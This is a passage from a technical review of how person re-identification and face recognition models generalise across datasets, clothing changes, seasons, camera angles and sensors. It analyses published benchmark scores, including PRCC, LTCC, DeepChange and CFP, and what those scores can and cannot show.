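| MSMT17 | 5 | 10 | 42.1 | 53.0 |
| MSMT17 | 10 | 5 | 54.0 | 65.5 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 5 | 3 | 70.6 | 80.1 |
| Market-1501 | 5 | 1 | 85.7 | 89.6 |

The paper describes matching the number of images only for the first row, so the other gaps may partly reflect differences in the amount of training data. A second network, TransReID, lost 14 points in the first setting and 13 in the second.

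In the same paper, CLIP-ReID scores 23.2% mAP on MSMT17 when trained on Market-1501, against 73.4% when trained on MSMT17 itself. This 50-point gap is more than four times the loss from new cameras on the same campus, though the ratio is rough because the two tests differ in the amount of training data and in the baseline score. Most of the cross-dataset gap on MSMT17 still appears to come from things that cameras on one campus share, which could be the clothing, the season, the style of the surroundings or the way the dataset's makers cropped the images.

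Even the 11-point loss is only partly an effect of shortcuts. A new camera brings a new background, but also a new height, angle and lens that the model never learned to handle. The 15-camera model also had more varied training data. A control model trained on the same number of images from ten or more cameras, none of them used in the test, would show how much of the loss comes from having few training cameras and how much from not having seen the test cameras.

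Two results suggest that the five-camera model learned something specific to its cameras. It beat the 15-camera model on those five cameras, even though the test used new people and images. Shifting and rescaling the embeddings for each camera, without any identity labels, also raised mAP on the unseen cameras from 42.1% to about 46%. This correction adds no information about what a person looks like, so at least those 4 points of the loss can't come from missing information in the pictures. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the bias to the background, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the background from that of the angle or the light.

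### What the gap doesn't show

The target-trained model also uses shortcuts. In a within-dataset test, the training and test images come from the same cameras, so any cue that works on those cameras raises the score. Part of the gap may therefore come from local cues that help the target-trained model, rather than from the transferred model's failure to recognise people, so a 45-point gap doesn't mean that shortcuts lower accuracy by 45 points. The five-camera model's advantage on its own cameras suggests that such gains from local cues exist.

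The scores also don't show whether the wrong matches shared the query's background, angle or clothing more often than expected by chance. A survey by Lee and colleagues comes closest to checking this, with maps of the image regions that two models relied on in MSMT17 pictures. MetaBIN often gave weight to the background, sometimes more than to the person, while ACL concentrated on the person. ACL also had the higher mAP, 21.7% against 18.8%. The survey shows these maps for only one person, and the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison illustrates reliance on the background more than it measures its effect.

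#### Gallery size and image quality

Market-1501 has about 16,000 gallery images and MSMT17 about 82,000. Both the transferred and the target-trained model search the same gallery, but a larger gallery can still widen the gap between them. Suppose every wrong image has the same small, independent chance of ranking above all the correct ones. A gallery 5.2 times as large then raises rank-1 accuracy to the power of 5.2:

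$$R_{\text{large}} = R_{\text{small}}^{5.2}$$

On Market-1501, MUVA's rank-1 accuracy is 94.9% when trained on Market-1501 itself and 82.7% when trained on MSMT17. In a gallery the size of MSMT17's, these scores would fall to about 76% and 37%, so the larger gallery alone would widen the gap from 12 to 39 points. On MSMT17, the actual gap between training on MSMT17 and training on Market-1501 is 32 points.

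This calculation exaggerates the effect, because errors cluster on hard queries, and a query that has already failed can't fail again. Even so, the wide gap on MSMT17 isn't by itself evidence that its recording conditions are especially unlike those of the other datasets.

The datasets also differ in how people were cropped from the video. The makers of Market-1501 used an older automatic detector, and Wei and colleagues used a newer one for MSMT17. *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* (2026) uses a version of CUHK03 with 14,097 automatically detected images and notes that these bring extra errors in detection and position. If a crop cuts off the feet or leaves a wide margin, the person appears at a different size and place in the picture. Lee and colleagues also mention wrong labels in CUHK03. A wrong label in the test set lowers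 every model's score, even if the model recognises the person perfectly.

#### Small test sets and similar places

Some of the most dramatic figures come from very small tests. Wei and colleagues count 934 people in PRID, but according to the survey, only 200 of them appear on both cameras. Only these 200 can be queries with a correct match, so a rank-1 accuracy of 2.0% means at most four successful searches.

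GRID has at most 250 queries, so a rank-1 of 59% has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points. The survey lists 59.4% for ReNorm and 59.8% for BAU, another method from 2024, a difference of one query. Researchers average their results over ten random splits of these datasets, which reduces the effect of any one split but doesn't add any people. Chance can't explain why DG-Net and ISGAN did so badly on GRID, but it may well determine which of two recent methods scores higher.

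The larger datasets, Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID, MSMT17 and CUHK03, all come from university campuses, so transfer among them covers a narrow range of people and places. In tests by Balasubramanian, CLIP-ReID trained on MSMT17 scored 40% to 58% mAP on the other three campus datasets, but only 16.3% on LaST, which spans many scenes and long periods, and 13.9% on IUSReID, which has heavy occlusion and unusual viewpoints. Without scores from models trained on LaST and IUSReID themselves, it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the new domain and how much from harder images.

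#### Is season one of the differences?

Papers often list season among the differences between re-ID datasets, but the evidence varies. Wei and colleagues suggest that season, along with light, resolution and background, may explain why models fail to transfer between CUHK03 and PRID. They support this with a few sample pictures and give no recording dates for either dataset. They are more specific about their own dataset, MSMT17, which they recorded on four days with different weather in a single month, taking three hours of video per camera each day, spread over morning, noon and afternoon. Xiang and colleagues describe Market-1501 as a summer dataset and DukeMTMC-reID as a winter one.

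Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID may differ in season. MUVA's gap is 28 points from Market-1501 to DukeMTMC-reID and 37 points in the other direction, but the two datasets also come from different countries, with different cameras and different students. Researchers would have to follow the same people into another season to isolate its effect, and a cross-dataset test can't do that because no person appears in both datasets.

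## Field recordings of the same people in other clothes, seasons and camera heights

Cross-dataset tests can't separate the effect of new recording conditions from the effects of new people, worse crops or wrong labels. Recording the same people on several occasions rules out most of these other causes. If a model finds Anna when she wears the coat from the query image but misses her in a different coat, neither her build nor the size of the gallery can be the reason.

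In field recordings, unlike rendered images, a new outfit tends to come with new light, another bag and sometimes another haircut, because people mostly change clothes between days. Researchers can't separate these changes afterwards, which limits how much of a drop in performance they can attribute to the clothes.

### Changed clothes on PRCC and LTCC

The PRCC dataset has 33,698 images of 221 people from three indoor cameras. Each person wears one outfit in front of cameras A and B and another in front of camera C. Matching A with B therefore tests recognition in the same clothes, and matching A with C tests recognition after a change of clothes. The test set has 71 people, so picking a person at random would be right about 1.4% of the time.

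In *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only*, Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained a plain ResNet-50 on PRCC with the ordinary identity loss. It ranked the right person first in 99.8% of searches when the clothes were the same and in 45.6% when they had changed. Its mAP fell from 97.9% to 43.3%. These drops occurred even though the training images showed each training person in both outfits.

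Camera C also differs from camera B in position and surroundings, and the test has no images from camera C in the original outfit to isolate this effect. Two further experiments by Gu and colleagues make clothing the likelier cause of most of the drop. In one, they cropped the head and feet out of the test images. Rank-1 accuracy hardly changed, at 96.7%, when people wore the same clothes, but it fell to 18.7% when they wore different ones. The model could therefore match people almost as well from the torso and legs alone, but only when their outfit stayed the same.

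In the other experiment, they retrained the network to name the outfit as well as the person, which pushes clothing information into the embedding. Same-clothes accuracy stayed at 99.5%, but changed-clothes accuracy fell from 45.6% to 33.1%. When training penalised clothing information instead, changed-clothes accuracy rose to 55.2%. The test people and cameras were the same in all three cases, so the 22-point gap between the two training methods came only from how they treated clothing.

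Even the changed-clothes score of 45.6% probably overstates how well the model recognizes people without relying on clothing, because some of it may come from clothes that didn't change. Maps of the regions the model responded to highlighted the face, shoulders and shoes, and Gu and colleagues point out that people in the training set mostly kept the same shoes. Xiao and colleagues show a person in PRCC who changed only their top and kept the same trousers.

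The LTCC dataset is closer to real surveillance. For *Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2020), Qian, Wang and colleagues took 24 hours of video over two months from an existing network of 12 cameras on three floors of an office building. Of the people recorded, 91 appear in more than one outfit and 61 in only one. The standard test accepts any image of the right person from another camera as a match, whatever the clothes, while the clothes-changing test accepts only images of that person in a different outfit.

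A ResNet-50 reached 58.8% rank-1 and 26.0% mAP in the standard test, but 20.1% and 9.0% in the clothes-changing test. The problem predates neural networks, since older methods with hand-designed image features also dropped, the best of them from 34.8% to 16.5% rank-1.

Clothing colour and texture can't explain the whole drop on LTCC. Qian and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on maps that mark the parts of the body but contain none of the photograph's colour or texture. Its rank-1 accuracy still fell from 19.9% to 7.5% on the clothes-changing test, a loss of 62%, compared with 66% for the network trained on the photographs. Some of the loss may come from garment outlines that remain visible in the maps, and some from posture, which can differ more between days than within one. The clothes-changing test also has fewer correct images per query, which alone makes a correct image less likely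 to rank first.

The two papers report different effects of outfit labels on LTCC. When Gu and colleagues added the outfit-naming task there, changed-clothes rank-1 fell from 28.1% to 21.9%, but mAP stayed at about 11%. In a similar experiment by Qian and colleagues, rank-1 went from 20.7% to 20.9%. The clear harm on PRCC may therefore be partly due to its simple design, in which each person has two outfits and one of them appears on only one camera.

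### Current scores

The table compares each model's same-clothes and changed-clothes scores, in percent. RLQ comes from *Coarse Attribute Prediction with Task Agnostic Distillation* (Pathak and Rawat, 2025), and MINER from *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026). TSPL, by Xiao and colleagues, takes a short text about the clothes. They also ran the LTCC tests of CLIP-ReID and CAL, a method by Gu and colleagues that penalises clothing information.

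| Dataset | Model | Rank-1, same clothes | Rank-1, changed clothes | mAP, same clothes | mAP, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | ResNet-50 (2022) | 99.8 | 45.6 | 97.9 | 43.3 |
| PRCC | RLQ (2025) | 100 | 64.0 | 99.8 | 63.2 |
| PRCC | TSPL (2026) | 100 | 68.0 | 99.5 | 60.0 |
| PRCC | MINER (2026) | 100 | 74.5 | 99.4 | 70.0 |
| LTCC | CAL | 81.5 | 39.8 | 65.7 | 17.9 |
| LTCC | CLIP-ReID | 84.7 | 36.2 | 66.2 | 19.6 |
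| LTCC | TSPL (2026) | 89.2 | 53.6 | 75.4 | 27.2 |

On PRCC, the rank-1 gap has narrowed from 54 points to about 26. On LTCC, TSPL still loses 36 points in rank-1 and 48 in mAP. MINER does better there when clothes have changed, with 60.2% rank-1 and 34.4% mAP, and reaches 93.8% and 67.7% in the standard test with mixed clothes. The MINER paper fine-tunes two pretrained networks. Its changed-clothes figures here are for the one based on EVA-CLIP, a large image-and-text model, but the other scores may come from either network.

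Progress on PRCC may be levelling off. In the comparison by Nir and colleagues, three methods from 2025 and 2026 score 74.3%, 74.4% and 74.5% rank-1. With 71 test people, these differences are too small to show which method is better.

Much of the improvement on LTCC seems to come from larger pretrained networks. The DIFFER method scores 58.2% rank-1 there with a large EVA-CLIP network, but only 36.5% with the smaller network that Xiao and colleagues use. Nir and colleagues found that MINER beat a baseline trained on the plain identity loss by only 6.5 rank-1 points, averaged over PRCC, LTCC and a set of celebrity photographs. Scores on PRCC depend less on pretraining, since one of the three methods at about 74% uses an ordinary ResNet-50.

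Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers, so comparisons within one paper are safer. Xiao and colleagues report that CLIP-ReID reaches 61.5% on PRCC with changed clothes, while Nir and colleagues report 17.5% and explain that the method wasn't trained for clothing changes.

#### Blurred images and short videos

Poor image quality accounts for some of the remaining errors. Pathak and Rawat describe how re-ID models group blurred and pixelated images together regardless of who is in them, which makes image quality another domain cue. They trained their model to give sharp images and artificially degraded copies similar embeddings, using a separate set of celebrity photographs. Changed-clothes rank-1 rose from 58.0% to 61.2% on PRCC and from 41.1% to 43.4% on LTCC. In LTCC's standard test it rose by only 0.4 points, apparently because a model that can match the outfit relies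 less on the fine detail that blur destroys.

Clothing changes sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly. Gu and colleagues built CCVID, which has 2,856 short videos of 226 people, from recordings made for research on how people walk. Each person has two to five outfits. A plain network that averaged its embeddings over a whole video reached 78.3% rank-1 with mixed clothes and 77.3% with changed clothes. Given only the first frame, it reached 65.0% and 63.1%. The videos mostly show one person at a time, so the network may have had a better view of the face and body than an office camera offers.

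The small loss on CCVID depended on how the network was trained. When training included the outfit-naming task, accuracy fell to 58.8% with mixed clothes and 46.2% with changed clothes. The videos still contained the information needed to recognise people in new outfits, but the retrained network made less use of it.

### Training data in which nobody changes clothes

In *Image-Text-Image Knowledge Transferring for Lifelong Person Re-Identification with Hybrid Clothing States*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2024) trained one model for both kinds of search on both kinds of data, using Market-1501, MSMT17, LTCC and PRCC. It reached 95.0% rank-1 on Market-1501 and 86.6% on MSMT17, but with changed clothes only 28.8% on LTCC and 47.6% on PRCC.

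Training the same network on the four datasets one after another, with PRCC last, gave 34.2% on LTCC, although training on later datasets usually erases some of what a network learned from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result of joint training to imbalance. The two datasets without clothing changes supply 5,602 of the people and the two with changes only 373, so the outfit was a reliable sign of identity for 15 out of every 16 people. Wan and colleagues found a similar effect with rendered images, where adding pictures in a repeated outfit made most models worse at matching people across outfits.

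The same paper suggests that the usual cross-dataset tests can favour models that depend on clothing, because people in those datasets wear the same clothes from camera to camera. Wang and colleagues compared models trained only on datasets without clothing changes. On five unfamiliar datasets of the same type, KRC averaged 57.2% mAP and a jointly trained CLIP model averaged 52.8%. On two unfamiliar datasets with clothing changes, the order reversed, with 13.3% for KRC and 22.0% for the CLIP model. The models differ in other ways, so clothing may not be the only reason. The trade-off is avoidable, since the method Wang and colleagues propose came first on both types, with 74.4% and 25.9%.

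### A year of surveillance footage

Xu and Zhu's DeepChange dataset covers the longest period, 12 months. They used 17 outdoor cameras from a working surveillance system in a 14-hectare residential area with shops, restaurants, a car park and construction sites. They took video from dawn to night on 7 to 10 randomly chosen days each month, in snow, rain and summer heat. The dataset contains 178,407 images of 1,121 people, including schoolchildren, delivery workers and a nun.

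A ResNet-50 trained on DeepChange reached 36.6% rank-1 accuracy but only 9.6% mAP. Xu and Zhu attribute the gap to clothing. One outfit gives little information about a person's other outfits, so the correct images in other clothes are scattered far down the ranking.

A rough calculation shows how this works. The test gallery has 62,956 images of 521 people, or about 120 per person. Suppose that 10 of the 120 correct images show the outfit from the query and take the first ten places, while the other 110 come so late that precision there is about 2%. The search counts as a rank-1 success, but its average precision is

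$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 110 \times 0.02}{120} \approx 0.10.$$

Xiao and colleagues' mixed-clothes test, built from PRCC, shows the same effect under simpler conditions. The query image comes from camera A, and the gallery shows the person in the same outfit from camera B and in a different outfit from camera C. CAL ranked the right person first in 99.5% of searches on this test (its rank-1 score), but in only 54.3% when all the correct images showed different clothes. A high rank-1 score in a mixed gallery may therefore show only that the model can match clothes.

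Camera bias may also raise rank-1 on DeepChange. Unlike the usual test, DeepChange's test counts images of the right person from the query's own camera as correct if they come from a different time and a different walk past the camera. A correct image can therefore share the query's background, angle and light. The published figures don't separate the effect of camera bias from that of clothing.

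Li, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report in *Unsupervised Long-Term Person Re-Identification with Clothes Change* that a ResNet-50 with no training on DeepChange ranked the right person first in 15.3% of searches, with an mAP of 2.1%. Picking one of the 521 people at random would succeed about 0.2% of the time. A general image network presumably beats chance by matching pictures that look alike overall, such as two showing the same coat in front of the same wall.

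The other reference point is a ResNet-50 trained without identity labels. It sorted the images into clusters by similarity and treated each cluster as a person. No label linked a woman's summer dress to her winter coat, yet the model reached 35.5% rank-1 and 9.6% mAP, almost exactly the scores of the network trained with labels. The training methods differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the labelled network learned little from the labels linking each person's different outfits.

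Some of the difficulty comes from information missing from the images. Xu and Zhu blurred the faces to protect privacy, so no model can use them. They also found it extremely hard to label people in masks, hats or heavy winter clothes, even after watching thousands of hours of video to get to know them.

Scores have improved considerably since then, but most correct images still rank low:

| Model | Rank-1 | mAP |
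|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Xu and Zhu (2021) | 36.6 | 9.6 |
| CAL (2022) | 54.0 | 19.0 |
| RLQ (2025) | 58.8 | 22.1 |
| TSPL (2026) | 54.5 | 22.7 |
| MINER, starting from DIFFER (2026) | 57.8 | 20.0 |
| MINER, starting from EVA-CLIP (2026) | 66.8 | 27.7 |

TSPL has a lower rank-1 than RLQ but a higher mAP, as one would expect if it finds more of the images in other clothes and fewer of the near-duplicates. Nobody has checked whether this is the reason.

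### How much is due to season

The published scores on DeepChange give almost no information about the effect of season, although the dataset seems ideal for measuring it. Spring or autumn clothes appear in 60% of the images, summer clothes in 33% and winter clothes in only 7%, or about 12,500 images. If the queries have the same mix and the model succeeded half as often on winter queries as on the others, overall rank-1 would be only about 1.3 points lower than if the model did equally well on all of them, so a severe winter problem could easily go unnoticed.

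The other datasets cover shorter periods and fewer seasons. The table draws on the comparison by Xu and Zhu, with *CHIRLA* added.

| Dataset | People | Cameras | Period | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 221 | 3 | several days | summer |
| LTCC | 152 | 12 | 2 months | summer |
| NKUP | 107 | 15 | 4 months | autumn and winter |
| CHIRLA | 22 | 7 | 7 months | not classified by season |
| DeepChange | 1,121 | 17 | 12 months | all seasons |

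Most clothes-changing scores come from PRCC and LTCC, which contain only summer clothes, so their large drops come from swapping one light outfit for another. The drop between summer and winter may well be larger, because a thick coat also hides the outline of the body, and a scarf or hood can hide the neck and hair. But that drop is less likely to come from a shortcut when everyone in the gallery wears a dark coat.

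CHIRLA is better designed to separate the effects of time and camera. Volunteers walked around connected offices in Spain during ten recording sessions over seven months, and were told to change clothes between sessions. In one test, a model has to find people on the same camera on a different day, in another on different cameras in the same session, and in a third on different cameras and different days. Running one model on all three tests would show how much accuracy it loses to the passage of time, how much to the change of camera, and whether the two losses add up.

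The dataset paper defines these tests but gives no scores for them. The results in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* come from searches within a single session, so they don't measure the effect of time passing. The dataset has only 22 people, with 6 to 13 per session, so even a complete set of scores would be imprecise. The recordings also took place indoors, where season changes people's appearance mainly through their clothing.

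There is therefore little evidence on the effect of season alone. Neither the DeepChange paper nor the later papers that test on its dataset break accuracy down by season or by the time between images, although every image has a time stamp. A useful analysis would run the summer queries twice against the same strangers in the gallery, first with the correct images showing different summer clothes and then with them showing winter clothes. The difference in accuracy would show what winter adds to an ordinary change of outfit. Without such a comparison, the claim that season breaks re-ID rests on the well-documented effect of changed clothes and the plausible assumption that people's clothes differ more between seasons than between days.

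### Camera height

The field datasets with clothing changes vary little in camera height. DeepChange's cameras hang between about 3 and 6 metres above the ground, and Xu and Zhu don't report accuracy by height.

Results from overhead cameras show that a steep angle doesn't by itself prevent recognition. Nir and colleagues entered the model MINER in TVRID, a 2026 competition in which all the cameras look straight down, faces are hidden and people keep the same clothes. MINER ranked the right person first in 99.8% of searches among colour images and in 97.2% among depth images, which record only the distance to each point. The figure was 91.5% when it had to match a colour image to depth images.

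The depth images contain no colour, so the shape of the head and shoulders seen from above must have been enough to tell most participants apart. But the query and gallery images were both taken from overhead, and the model had trained on overhead views. The competition therefore shows that overhead images contain usable information about identity, but it did not test whether a model can match an overhead view to one taken at eye level.

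AG-ReID, CARGO and AG-VPReID are datasets for the harder task of matching people between ground cameras and drones. The basic test compares a model's ground-to-ground score with its air-to-ground score. A lower air-to-ground score can have several causes. A drone films people from above, usually from further away, so their shoulders partly hide their legs and they cover fewer pixels. The model might fail because these details are missing, because it never learned how people look from above, or because its embedding groups images by camera height.

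If a model reliably matches drone images to each other in air-to-air searches but fails to match them to ground images, the drone images contain enough information for at least some kinds of matching. To detect a bias towards the camera's height, researchers would also need a gallery that mixes both views, because a bias that affects every gallery image equally hardly changes the ranking.

### The cost of ignoring clothing

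Wang and colleagues object that a model that ignores clothes gives up some of the best evidence available when people haven't changed them. How much accuracy is lost depends on how hard the search is without clothing cues. On PRCC the loss is close to zero, because nearly every method already scores 100% rank-1 in the same clothes. LTCC leaves more room for a loss. With the same clothes, FIRe², which was designed for clothing changes, reached 79.9% rank-1 and 59.4% mAP, while CLIP-ReID, which has no mechanism for them, reached 84.7% and 66.2%. With changed clothes, FIRe² led by 8 points in rank-1, but the two were about equal in mAP.

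These two methods differ in more than their treatment of clothing. TSPL allows a closer comparison because the same trained network can run with the text "changed" or "unchanged". On LTCC with the same clothes, the wrong text lowered rank-1 from 88.2% to 86.1% and mAP by the 5 points reported earlier. With changed clothes, it lowered rank-1 from 52.0% to 48.5%.

From these figures one can work out when it pays to play down clothing. Let $q$ be the share of searches in which the person has changed. If the averages carry over to a mixture of searches, the "changed" setting gives the better rank-1 when

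$$3.5\,q > 2.1\,(1-q),$$

that is, when more than about 38% of people have changed. For mAP, where the corresponding differences are 1.8 and 5.1 points, the share has to exceed 74%. An operator who wants one good match should therefore switch sooner than one who wants every image of the person. On PRCC, playing down clothing is better for mAP as soon as about 4% have changed, because the same-clothes searches there are so easy. No single break-even point holds for all camera networks.

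Clothing can help identify a person even after they change outfits. Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of preparing TSPL for changed clothes. One removed the clothing part of each training person's description, and the other averaged the descriptions of all the person's outfits, which keeps what the outfits have in common. Averaging gave higher rank-1 accuracy than removal on both LTCC (52.0% versus 48.0%) and PRCC (67.0% versus 64.9%). One possible reason is that people have clothing habits, so someone who wore a loose dark shirt on Monday is more likely than a stranger to wear another on Thursday.

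Colour also remains useful over a whole year. When Xu and Zhu trained and tested a ResNet-50 on greyscale versions of DeepChange, rank-1 fell from 36.6% to 30.0% and mAP from 9.6% to 7.0%. With only the outlines of objects, they fell to 16.1% and 3.2%. The network had been pretrained on colour photographs, which puts the other versions at a disadvantage, and colour shows hair and skin as well as clothes. Combining the colour image with the greyscale and outline versions worked better than colour alone, reaching 41.7% rank-1 and 11.0% mAP. The gain came from adding evidence that doesn't depend on colour while keeping clothing colour for the searches where it still helps.

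## Face recognition tests across pose, distance and camera

A face recognition system first finds the face, crops it, and rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in roughly standard positions. A network then computes an embedding from the crop. Cropping removes most of the coats, bags and walls that fill much of a re-ID image, so a new outfit should matter far less than it does in re-ID. Changes of angle, distance and camera still change how the face itself looks in the crop.

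### What cropping leaves behind

Alignment corrects a face's position, size and tilt towards one shoulder. It can't turn a profile into a front view or remove shadows, blur, glasses, beards or the effects of the sensor's response to light, so a face model can still learn these nuisance factors.

Training probably rewards the use of pose, distance and camera cues in face recognition less than it rewards the use of clothing in re-ID. A typical re-ID dataset shows each person in one outfit on a few cameras, while public face models learn mostly from web photographs of celebrities, which can span many years and places. As explained earlier, a cue $c$ can by itself reduce the loss by at most $H(c) - H(c \mid y)$. If every celebrity's photographs contain the same mix of angles as the whole collection, the two terms are equal, and the angle alone gives no information about identity.

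This protection is weaker when there are only a few photographs of each person. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Meta Face Recognition in Unseen Domains*, took a network pretrained on a large celebrity collection and trained it further on three small sets with between three and four photographs per person. They then tested it on 1,000 people from a fourth set. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the network accepted 74.5% of same-person pairs before the extra training and only 10.9% afterwards. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the network learned details of the training images that don't carry over to others. Part of the drop came from the extra training's new classifier, which started with random weights. With better starting weights, the network still accepted 56.6% of same-person pairs.

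Clothing and backgrounds can also spoil a face test even when the model has not learned to rely on them. NIST (2021) removed pictures from its frontal mugshot tests, including profile views, tattoos that contained faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. Measured error rates fell for every algorithm. A network can still match a profile view to the right person, but it cannot identify the person from a face on a tattoo, a T-shirt or a wall, whatever cues it uses.

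### Frontal and profile photographs

*Frontal to Profile Face Verification in the Wild* (Sengupta et al., 2016) introduced CFP, a dataset of celebrities photographed from the front and from the side. People judging whether two photographs showed the same person were right 96.24% of the time for two frontal views and 94.57% for a frontal view and a profile. A deep network did about as well as people on frontal pairs but reached only 84.91% when one face was in profile. Every algorithm tested lost more than 10% in accuracy between frontal pairs and frontal-profile pairs.

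People made errors on 5.43% of the frontal-to-profile pairs and the network on 15.09%. If both had the same information, at least 9.66 points of the network's errors had a cause other than missing information. But people may have had somewhat more information, because some may have recognised the celebrities in the photographs from memory, and they may have seen more of the hair and head than the network did. Still, *A Comparison of Human and Automated Face Verification Accuracy* found that people also did much better than algorithms on IJB-A, another collection of unconstrained face photographs.

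A test that only compares frontal views with profiles is poorly suited to detecting a pose shortcut. Every pair has the same difference in angle, so a shared angle never makes two different people score as more similar. To show whether a model confuses people because they face the same way, a test also has to compare profiles of different people.

Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Pose Robust Face Recognition*, looked at such errors in a network that scored 99.3% on LFW, an older benchmark of celebrity photographs. The network easily mistook profiles of different people for the same person, and could fail to match a person's profile with their frontal photograph. An embedding that encodes the angle would produce both errors, as the earlier arithmetic on similarity thresholds showed. But Cao and colleagues present these as examples, which don't establish how many of the network's errors followed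 this pattern.

*Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk from NIST (Grother, 2026), showed that at a fixed threshold, the false match rate and the false non-match rate both rise as the head turns away from the camera. Missing information easily explains the rise in false non-matches, but not the rise in false matches.

To see why, suppose a system's score is a true likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of a pair of images $x$ if they show one person, divided by the probability if they show two. Its average over pairs of different people can't exceed 1:

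$$\sum_x P(x \mid \text{different}) \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{same})}{P(x \mid \text{different})} \;\le\; 1.$$

If more than one in a million of these pairs scored above a million, the average would be greater than 1. A threshold of a million therefore keeps the false match rate at or below one in a million for every kind of image, however poor. Blurred or turned faces push the ratio towards 1, so the system rejects more pairs of the same person.

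When false matches on profiles exceed the rate the operator intended, the system gives too much weight to similarity between two profiles. The embedding may encode the angle, or the network may never have learned which details distinguish one person's profile from another's. Neither explanation requires a link between angle and identity in the training data, so the excess false matches are evidence that a nuisance cue affects the scores, but not necessarily evidence of a domain shortcut.

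Pose errors also don't seem to come only from missing information. Pal and colleagues, in *Is Pose Really Solved?*, ignore the half of the face that is partly hidden when the head turns. Their models became highly robust to pose, and on the CFP benchmark they outperformed recent models trained on the same data. Discarding half the face can't add information, so the other models must have been using the available information poorly.

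#### Current accuracy on profiles

In 2019, NIST reported that a few algorithms could match side views to frontal photographs about as accurately as the best algorithms of around 2010 matched frontal photographs to each other. By 2024, several algorithms ranked the right person first in about 95% of side-view searches in a database of 1.6 million people, according to slides by ROC (2024), a face recognition company. ROC notes that these are police photographs, taken under controlled conditions.

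This result also gives a rough idea of how much information a profile view contains. Picking one of 1.6 million equally likely people takes ln 1,600,000, or 14.3 nats. By Fano's inequality, if 95% of such picks are correct, the average uncertainty left is at most about 0.9 nats, so the pictures supply at least about 13.4 nats. Some of that information may come from hair and lighting rather than the face, since both would match if police took the frontal and side views in one session.

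To illustrate the progress, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with later pictures. With algorithms from about 2023, searches succeeded at angles of up to 60°. In the 2026 version, a full 90° profile from 2014 also returned the portrait in first place with a high score. These pictures are all of one man, so they show what is possible but don't give an error rate.

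### New sensors, glasses and identity photographs

Guo and colleagues designed two tests of face recognition in domains that a model hasn't seen. Both start with a base model, a network trained on a large collection of celebrity faces. They then allow further training on small sets that divide celebrities into four groups, labelled Caucasian, Asian, African and Indian.

The first test, GFR-R, holds out one group and trains on the other three. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the base model accepted 89.6% of same-person pairs in the Caucasian group, 82.2% in the Indian, 78.0% in the Asian and 74.5% in the African group. Guo and colleagues suggest that the large collection consists mainly of Caucasian people. These gaps are failures under distribution shift, but they are weak evidence of domain shortcuts. Facial features typical of a group belong to the person, not to the recording conditions,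 and a shortage of training examples is the simpler explanation.

The second test, GFR-V, is more relevant to nuisance factors. Models train on all four groups and are tested on five datasets, each with a different change between the two photographs in a pair. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.01%. "Ordinary training" adds the four small sets to the large collection, and "meta-learning" is the paper's proposed method.

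| Change between the photographs | Base model | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96.55 | 96.75 | 97.25 |
| Visible light to near-infrared | 69.27 | 71.35 | 81.92 |
| Head turned by 45° | 98.83 | 98.96 | 99.96 |
| Glasses | 85.92 | 86.77 | 90.79 |
| Identity-card photograph to picture taken on the spot | 86.71 | 87.10 | 92.96 |

The near-infrared test is the hardest. It compares near-infrared query images with gallery photographs taken in visible light, and skin, hair and eyes differ in brightness between the two. The base model rejected almost a third of the correct pairs.

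Meta-learning imitates a move to a new domain during training. In each round, the method uses three groups to propose a change to the network's weights $\theta$, then checks how well the changed network does on the fourth. It minimises

$$\gamma L_S(\theta) + (1-\gamma)\, L_T(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta)),$$

where $L_S$ is the loss on the three groups, $L_T$ the loss on the fourth, $\alpha$ the size of the proposed step and $\gamma$ a weight that the authors set to 0.5. For small steps, the second loss is approximately $L_T(\theta) - \alpha \nabla L_T \cdot \nabla L_S$. Training therefore favours weights at which the changes that help on the three groups also help on the fourth. A cue that works only in the three groups loses some of its advantage.

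Meta-learning accepted 10.6 points more of the near-infrared pairs than ordinary training did, though both trained on the same photographs, none of them in near-infrared. Those pairs evidently contained enough information to match them. The gain more likely came from learning facial features that are useful in general than from removing a shortcut based on the camera. The four training groups differ in the people they show, not in the type of light, so nothing in them marks infrared brightness as a nuisance. The method also uses different loss functions, which may explain part of the gain. GFR-R provides a partial check, with the method training on three groups and holding one of them back in each round. In one of these tests, Guo and colleagues kept the loss on the held-back group but computed it without first making the proposed change to the weights. This removed about 3 of the 7 points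 gained over the base model.

Glasses are probably the closest thing to clothing that remains after cropping. A network trained on a copy of the celebrity collection with artificial glasses added to the faces accepted 90.14% of the pairs in that test, about 4 points more than the base model, so missing information can't explain that difference either.

Scores at very strict thresholds can be unreliable. For heads turned by 45°, the base model accepted 98.83% of the correct pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%, but only 61.54% at 0.001%. The dataset allows about 1.4 million comparisons between different people, so a rate of 0.001% corresponds to only 14 false matches. A few pairs of lookalikes can therefore determine the threshold and, with it, the score.

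#### How much retraining recovers

*Private Face Recognition Training Dataset Publication via Identity-Decoupled and Geometry-Preserving Face Distillation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AdaFace trained on public web photographs with the same model after further training that included images from the new domain. This is closer to the re-ID practice of comparing against a model trained on the target domain. The figures are recognition scores in percent, and the last column is the gain divided by the difference between the first score and 100%.

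| New domain | Before | After training on the domain | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ages | 85.02 | 92.13 | 47 |
| Surveillance | 89.75 | 93.81 | 40 |
| Large head turns | 88.97 | 89.72 | 7 |
| Near-infrared | 95.00 | 97.48 | 50 |

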